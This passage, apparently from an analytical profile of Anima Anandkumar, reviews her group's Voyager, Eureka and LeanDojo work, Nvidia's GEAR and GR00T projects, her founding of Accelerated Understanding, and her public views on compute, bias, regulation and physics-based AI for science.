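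The team then removed or replaced parts of Voyager. It found 93% fewer items when its tasks came in random order, and 73% fewer without the second GPT-4 to check success. It found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the older GPT-3.5 did. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages.

Voyager's library of saved programs made little difference for early tools, as the table shows, but it helped in a new world. The team emptied the character's inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks, including making a diamond pickaxe and a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but took longer without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 on its own and succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. The saved programs were therefore somewhat useful on their own, although most of the ability seems to have come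 from GPT-4.

Voyager received the state of the game as text, and Mineflayer handled the movements, so it avoided most of what makes a physical robot difficult to control. Because Voyager could not see, people had to help it build a house and a portal by looking at the result and describing the mistakes, or by breaking the job into steps. This reliance on text is a little awkward given Anandkumar's later criticism of language-only AI. Voyager also depended on GPT-4, a closed model that only OpenAI could inspect or change, and that cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

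### Eureka: GPT-4 writes the reward

A robot hand needs many small, fast joint movements and has no equivalent of Mineflayer's command to craft an item. A language model is poorly suited to writing those movements one by one. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) returned to reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 write the reward function, the code that scores the robot's behaviour. Experts usually write reward functions by trial and error. In a survey the team cites, 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said their own rewards were less than optimal.

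Eureka works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 different reward functions.
2. For each one that runs, a simulated robot trains on it. A separate measure of success, written by people, scores the result.
3. Eureka takes the best reward and reports to GPT-4 how each of its terms changed during training.
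4. GPT-4 uses this report to write 16 revised versions. A complete search has five rounds.

In one example the hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 arrived at this reward:

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin

The first term increases as the object nears the target orientation, the second increases as the fingertips near the object, and the third penalizes turning too fast. Between versions, GPT-4 changed a constant in the rotation term, gave the distance term a different mathematical form and added the spin penalty. It could make such edits because it received a report on each term, whereas a single score does not show which part of a reward failed. When the team gave GPT-4 only the overall score, average performance on a set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

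Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% probably includes ties, because the detailed results show Eureka matching or exceeding the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all 9 in one set and 15 of 20 in the other), which is also 83%.

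It is also unclear how much of Eureka's success came from being better at designing rewards and how much from making more attempts. The team ran five searches per task, which let Eureka try up to 400 reward functions and choose among them using the same measure as the final comparison. However, experts had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. On the tasks the team tried, starting Eureka from a human reward gave better results than either alone, which suggests it could be useful as an assistant to people who design rewards.

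The best-known demonstration was a simulated five-fingered hand spinning a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then trained further on a sequence of positions that made up a spin. It completed many spins in a row after both stages, but could not complete one with either stage alone. The spins were done only in simulation. Eureka needed a simulator fast enough to train hundreds of robots, and the team used Isaac Gym, which Nvidia had built to run on its GPUs.

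### LeanDojo and the claim to be first

In theorem proving, as in Voyager's loop, a model proposes a step and a program reports whether it worked. The program here is Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) released software that extracts training data from Lean and lets a model try proof steps in it. It also released 98,734 theorems with proofs, and ReProver, a language model that looks up useful earlier results before it proposes a step. ReProver trained in five days on one GPU. It proved 51.2% of the test theorems, compared with 47.6% for a version without the lookup and 29.0% for GPT-4. Its rate fell to 26.3% on a harder test, where every proof needed an earlier result that no training proof had used.

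In her Daedalus essay, Anandkumar calls LeanDojo "the first open-source framework combining language models with Lean". This is defensible in the sense that nobody had previously put the data, the connection to Lean and a trained model into one open package. Stanislas Polu and colleagues had already released lean-gym, an open-source tool that let a model run proof steps in Lean, and LeanDojo reuses some of its code. LeanStep, another earlier tool, extracted training data. Yang and colleagues make a narrower claim, that they released the first open-source provers based on language models that used no private data. LeanDojo was also more reliable than lean-gym, wrongly rejecting 1.4% of correct human proofs compared with 21.1%.

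Anandkumar writes in an essay that LeanDojo "has ushered in this revolution in math AI". Lean itself has become central to the field. As she points out, several of the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad used Lean or a similar checker. By late 2026, researchers were also using Lean to verify AI proofs of famous open problems. But a system can use Lean without using LeanDojo, and she does not trace these results back to LeanDojo.

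*LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LeanDojo, came from Caltech without Nvidia's involvement, with Anandkumar as last author. It combines the earlier tools with a code editor for mathematicians who do not program. By then, several other systems could connect a model to Lean, including Pantograph and Kimina Lean Server. LeanDojo-v2 itself uses Pantograph to run and search for proofs.

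### From Anandkumar's group to GEAR

Anandkumar was the last author on all four of the 2022 and 2023 papers, a place that usually goes to the project's senior researcher. She was one of two equal advisers on the three agent papers, with Zhu on MineDojo and with Fan on Voyager and Eureka. Fan led MineDojo as an Nvidia researcher. Guanzhi Wang, who held a Caltech fellowship, led Voyager as an Nvidia intern, and Yecheng Jason Ma of the University of Pennsylvania led Eureka, also as an Nvidia intern. Kaiyu Yang led LeanDojo as a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech. The author lists do not show how many of the ideas were Anandkumar's. Because Fan and Zhu had helped direct the agent work while she was at Nvidia, the company could continue it after she left.

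Fan and Zhu founded a new group, Generalist Embodied Agent Research (GEAR), in February 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GEAR research group created to develop AI robots and NPCs*). In a notice that month, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department described GEAR's mission as building foundation models for agents "in virtual and physical worlds" (UW ECE, 2024). The group planned to develop game-playing agents as well as robots. GEAR is now one of five teams in Jan Kautz's Learning and Perception Research group (NVIDIA, *LPR Group*).

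In March 2024 Nvidia announced Project GR00T, an effort to build a foundation model for humanoid robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the project's first open model, which has two connected parts. A vision-language model interprets the camera image and a written instruction, and a second network generates the movements. The model has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language part. Unlike Voyager, it works from images, and its developers tested it on a physical humanoid as well as in simulation.

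Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Texas, according to *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on the company's blog (Docca, 2026). The model predicts the robot's next movements and the next camera images together, so it can learn from ordinary videos of people, which show the results of an action but contain no robot commands. MineDojo's videos also lacked commands. MineCLIP trained on about 2,800 hours of clips, whereas GR00T 2 used about 403,000 hours of first-person video and 33,500 hours of demonstrations from robots and handheld grippers. These figures come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese site Huxiu (易, 2026).

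易 reports that on 50 tasks the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without any examples and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task. Nvidia planned to release the model's weights and code in December. The company has a commercial interest in getting more people to use its robot software. Rojas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* that in October it had added a reference design for a humanoid to the same platform, Isaac.

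Fan, still co-lead of GEAR and by 2026 a director at Nvidia, opened his talk at the November conference by joking that winter was coming for robotics researchers, because general-purpose language models could now control robots directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 robot benchmark but needed 18.56 seconds for each decision. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second to predict an action. This speed gives specialized models an advantage in tasks that need quick reactions, though probably less of one in planning. Nvidia is pursuing both approaches. Docca also describes "agentic robotics", in which leading AI models write the code that runs a physical robot, much as GPT-4 did for a Minecraft character in Voyager.

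## Leaving Nvidia, and how the post shaped what she said in public

Anandkumar's CV gives the year she left Nvidia, 2023, but not the month. She was still at the company when she recorded her podcast for ACM. In it she talked about a paper due at a conference that summer, and the transcript is dated 10 August, so she probably left in the second half of the year.

Business Insider's *Anima Anandkumar, a former Nvidia director, now at CalTech, uses AI* (2024) reported that Anandkumar had left the private sector "to return full time to academia". She later told New India Abroad that AI would have its deepest effect on science through collaboration with other faculty members, and that being at Caltech was "the next part of the journey".

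### A company of her own

After leaving Nvidia, Anandkumar started a company alongside her work at Caltech. She founded it in early 2024 with Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer, according to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026). The company, Accelerated Understanding, did not launch publicly until 25 August 2026, so Business Insider may not have known about it when it described her as a full-time academic in October 2024.

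Dastin interviewed the founders before the launch for the Reuters article *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. They are building one general model for physics, based on neural operators, and plan to sell it to businesses for work such as designing chips, controlling robots and searching geological data. They said that in tests the model took in 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what the main Anthropic and Google language models can typically accept.

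The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. If a piece of data is one number, a single FourCastNet snapshot holds about 21 million of them (20 variables on a 720 × 1440 grid), so five trillion would cover about 165 years of global weather at four snapshots a day. Physical data is bulkier and more repetitive than text, so the figure is evidence that the model can handle very large simulations, but not that it understands more than a language model does.

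Anandkumar told Dastin that the idea went back to Nvidia, where Jensen Huang, the chief executive, encouraged her to pursue it. Huang had presented her work on neural operators at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2021. She recalled that when she mentioned that AI could eat theoretical physicists' lunch, he replied, "I want it to eat all their lunches." Nvidia did not answer when Reuters asked whether it was backing the company. Anandkumar said that computing providers had supplied the hardware for developing the model, but she would not name them.

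In late 2024 Vik Bajaj, a biotech investor, proposed that Anandkumar and Jenik help lead Project Prometheus, a startup backed by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, but they kept building their own company.

Anandkumar kept her Caltech chair while at Nvidia, so "return to academia" is a poor description of her move. Within months of leaving, she was again combining her professorship with work at a company. The main change was that she owned part of the new company.

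### Computing power

If Anandkumar's job at Nvidia shaped her public views, some of them should have changed when she joined or left. Her views on computing power are the obvious ones to check, because Nvidia sells more chips when people believe they need more computing power.

In 2022, while she was a director at Nvidia, Anandkumar told Carnegie Council that current hardware was not enough for the harder problems in science. Her rough estimate was that simulating the next ten years of climate at 1 km resolution would take about 10¹¹ times more computing than was available. This was good publicity for Nvidia, which sells computing hardware, but she made a similar point after she left. In *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), an interview in Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, she said that the range of problems one physics model could solve would depend on "how much computational power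 we can get".

Anandkumar was also trying to use computing resources more efficiently before Nvidia announced her lab. Her tensor algorithms saved memory, and her CV lists two papers from a 2018 machine learning conference on making neural networks more efficient, one about training them and the other about running them with fewer multiplications.

Her claims about speed also suited Nvidia because replacing a conventional simulation with a neural operator moves the work from ordinary processors to GPUs, even though it reduces the total amount of computing. In 2023 she repeated the 45,000-fold figure for weather to ACM and added that her methods were about 700,000 times faster for modelling carbon dioxide pumped underground. She continued to make similar claims after leaving, telling New India Abroad that a gaming computer with a consumer GPU could now produce a two-week forecast in under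 a minute.

Anandkumar's later vocabulary has one clear trace of Nvidia. When Shaastra asked her in 2024 whether countries needed indigenous AI models, she agreed and added that Huang likes to call this "sovereign" AI. The term is useful to a chip maker because a government that wants its own models needs computers to train them on. Anandkumar gave different reasons, saying that models should understand local culture as well as language and should help with regional goals in areas such as energy and climate.

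She criticised large technology companies over access to computing while she worked for one. She told Carnegie Council that companies had kept so many large models closed that outside researchers could not study their biases or possible harms. This took some independence, but it did not conflict with Nvidia's interests, because the public research computing she wanted would also need chips.

She has supported open source before, during and after her time at Nvidia. At Amazon she worked with MXNet, an open-source deep learning framework. At Nvidia she promoted TensorLy, and afterwards her Caltech group released LeanDojo-v2. Supporting open source will be harder at Accelerated Understanding, because releasing the model could mean giving away the product.

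### Bias, regulation and risk

Anandkumar was already outspoken when Nvidia hired her in 2018. That year, she was among those who campaigned for the NIPS conference to drop its acronym, which invited sexist jokes. The organisers renamed it NeurIPS in November. The New York Times also gave her a Good Tech Award that year for her work on diversity in technology.

Anandkumar's record on facial recognition best supports the idea that a job can keep someone quiet. At Amazon, she had worked on Rekognition, a service that analyses faces in images. In April 2019, while at Nvidia, she and other AI researchers signed an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Speaking with Carnegie Council in 2022, she described facial recognition systems that had classified members of Congress as criminals "with high confidence". She did not name Amazon, but the example matches a 2018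 test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs.

She criticized the product after she had left the company that made it. She may have felt freer to speak, but she may also have been responding to evidence of bias in commercial face analysis, much of which was new in 2018 and 2019.

Her most detailed comments on regulation date from her time at Nvidia. She told Carnegie Council that companies had an incentive to hype their systems and that disclosing how a system fails was the most important starting point. She wanted developers to test a system on enough data and publish the results before launching it widely. She thought the rules should differ by field, with stricter requirements in health care and transport. Nvidia sold computers for self-driving cars, so stricter transport rules would also have affected Nvidia.

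In the same interview the host, Anja Kaspersen, asked whether people could safely interrupt an AI agent once it was part of a larger system. Anandkumar answered by talking about transparency and disclosure. She said that AI was automating biased decisions "at planet scale" and that some of the changes might be irreversible. She was worried about how ordinary systems affect people, especially those poorly represented in the training data, and did not raise the possibility of a system that resists control.

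Her answers to ACM the following year had the same emphasis. Asked about ethics, she talked about misinformation, bias and toxic output, and about Caltech's new Center for Science, Society and Public Policy, where she hoped to work out how to test generative models at scale. For robotic surgery and self-driving cars she wanted algorithms with guarantees, since "a few test cases" would not convince anybody. The host did not ask about human extinction and she did not bring it up, although it was a prominent topic that spring, when many AI researchers and company heads signed a public statement about it. Her not mentioning it is weak evidence of what she thought.

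After leaving Nvidia, Anandkumar still talked about bias, but more as a practical problem for users. She told Shaastra about BiasTestGPT, a tool that lets people choose which social groups and language models to test. She argued that no single correction could work everywhere, because good medical advice may need to differ between groups, while a hiring decision should not rest on stereotypes. In a Bluesky post from 2025 or earlier, she recommended using AI as a tool "rather than being afraid of AI".

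She seems to have talked less about regulation after she left, the opposite of what one would expect if Nvidia had been restraining her. This is partly because Kaspersen's podcast was about AI and equality, whereas later interviewers mostly wanted to hear about physics.

### The argument about experiments

Anandkumar's most developed public position since leaving is about what language models can do for science. In her Daedalus essay, Anandkumar sets it out roughly like this:

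1. Science has plenty of ideas. Testing them in the laboratory is what takes the time and money.
2. A system built on a language model can generate hypotheses from scientific text, but text alone is unlikely to tell it which ones will work in the physical world.
3. Someone still has to test them, so more hypotheses mean more experiments. A search for a needle in a haystack does not get easier when the haystack grows.
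4. AI would therefore do most for science by predicting what an experiment would show, so that researchers could skip most of the experiments.
5. That takes training on physical data and physical laws, at scales from atoms to the planet, and neural operators suit the job because they work at any resolution.

She credits language models with gold-medal performance in mathematics contests and with changing how people write software, and she accepts that they may be part of scientific discovery.

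Her best example is a medical catheter, where bacteria can swim upstream and infect the patient. Her team used a neural operator to simulate how fluid and bacteria would move past obstacles of different shapes inside the tube, then made and tested the best design. Bacterial contamination fell about a hundredfold, and the team needed only one set of physical experiments. She told Business Standard that the model also gives "directional feedback". Because a neural operator is differentiable, researchers can calculate how a small change in the design would affect the result, and adjust the design accordingly.

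The catheter is a favourable case, though, because physicists already have good equations for fluids. In many other fields the equations are unknown or take far too much computation to solve, and researchers would first have to collect the training data by experiment.

The essay also includes an example that counts against her own approach. She notes that researchers announced 2.2 million AI-discovered structures for new materials, and that many of the materials did not work as predicted. The structures came from Google DeepMind's GNoME, which learned from physical calculations on crystals, not from text, so a model trained on physical data can also add to the number of candidates that researchers have to sort through.

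### What language models can already do

Claims about the limits of language models become outdated quickly. Anandkumar told ACM in 2023 that ChatGPT would not easily solve the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, because the questions required deep understanding. She was probably right about that year's models. After her 2025 TIME award, she told New India Abroad that truly unsolved problems would remain the domain of human experts "for some time". By late 2026, AI had proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics.

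A computer can check a mathematical proof without a laboratory, however, so a fairer test of the Daedalus argument is whether language models can propose ideas that hold up in experiments. Anandkumar grants in the essay that they have had some success in specific cases, such as predicting how to synthesise chemicals and finding new uses for existing drugs.

These successes weaken the second step of her argument, and skill at calculation could weaken it further. Many bad ideas in physics fail on paper because they contradict a known law or predict an effect too small to matter. A model that calculates reliably can discard those ideas before anyone runs an experiment, leaving fewer to test. Her claim that experiments are the bottleneck still stands, because calculation from known theory cannot yet establish whether a new drug is safe.

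Anandkumar complained to Shaastra that a chatbot asked about tomorrow's weather might look it up in an app, because it cannot simulate the weather internally. For most purposes this hardly matters if the app is good, and a model may not need to contain a simulator in order to use one. Her own group's Eureka similarly paired GPT-4 with a separate simulator.

In 2026 she told Business Standard that language models lack the ability "to simulate innately" what will happen in an experiment. The weak point is "innately", because a language model that can write code can run a conventional solver or call a neural operator, and could use the operator's directional feedback. Science would still need fast and accurate simulators, and neural operators may turn out to be the best available. But that is a much more modest claim than the one she made to Dastin, that physics should replace language at the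 centre of how people think about intelligence.

She made the bigger claim in Delhi on 12 November 2026, at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit. Hindustan Times' *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world* (2026) presented her talk as a corrective to the industry's obsession with chatbots and autonomous agents. She expected the consequential breakthroughs of the next few years to come from scientific discovery, with AI connecting several disciplines, according to Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026). She also stressed accuracy and called speed only part of the story (Hindustan Times, *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI’s story in science*, 2026), a welcome change of emphasis after years of headline speed-ups.

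### Where the argument came from

Nvidia's interests do not explain this argument well. The company's chips train both language and physics models, and it gains nothing when a prominent former director tells people to stop obsessing over its largest customers' products.

Her research explains more of what she said in public. She told Shaastra that neural operators were "more of an accident" that came out of conversations with Caltech's applied mathematicians and followed earlier work on landing drones safely. She was also making an early version of the argument before she had a company to promote. In her ACM interview, she said that generative AI could design a fashionable shoe without any guarantee that it would be comfortable to walk in, and concluded that "we cannot escape physics".

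Her commercial interest is the most recent of the three, but it is now the largest. She is a founder of a company whose product uses neural operators, so she has an obvious reason to tell businesses that language models are not enough. Her tone has also changed, from excitement in 2023 about bringing advances in generative AI to science to setting physics against language by 2026. The growing attention to language models may partly explain this, since a researcher with a different approach would have had more to argue against each year.

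Readers of the Daedalus essay could not easily have taken her interest into account. Its biographical note lists Caltech, Nvidia and Amazon but leaves out her company, Accelerated Understanding, which was about two years old and had not yet launched. Her interest does not make the argument wrong, and her customers may provide better evidence than her essays. She told Business Standard that the company is already working with chip makers, but would not name them. If they can show that her model saved them rounds of physical prototypes, that would support her main claim.
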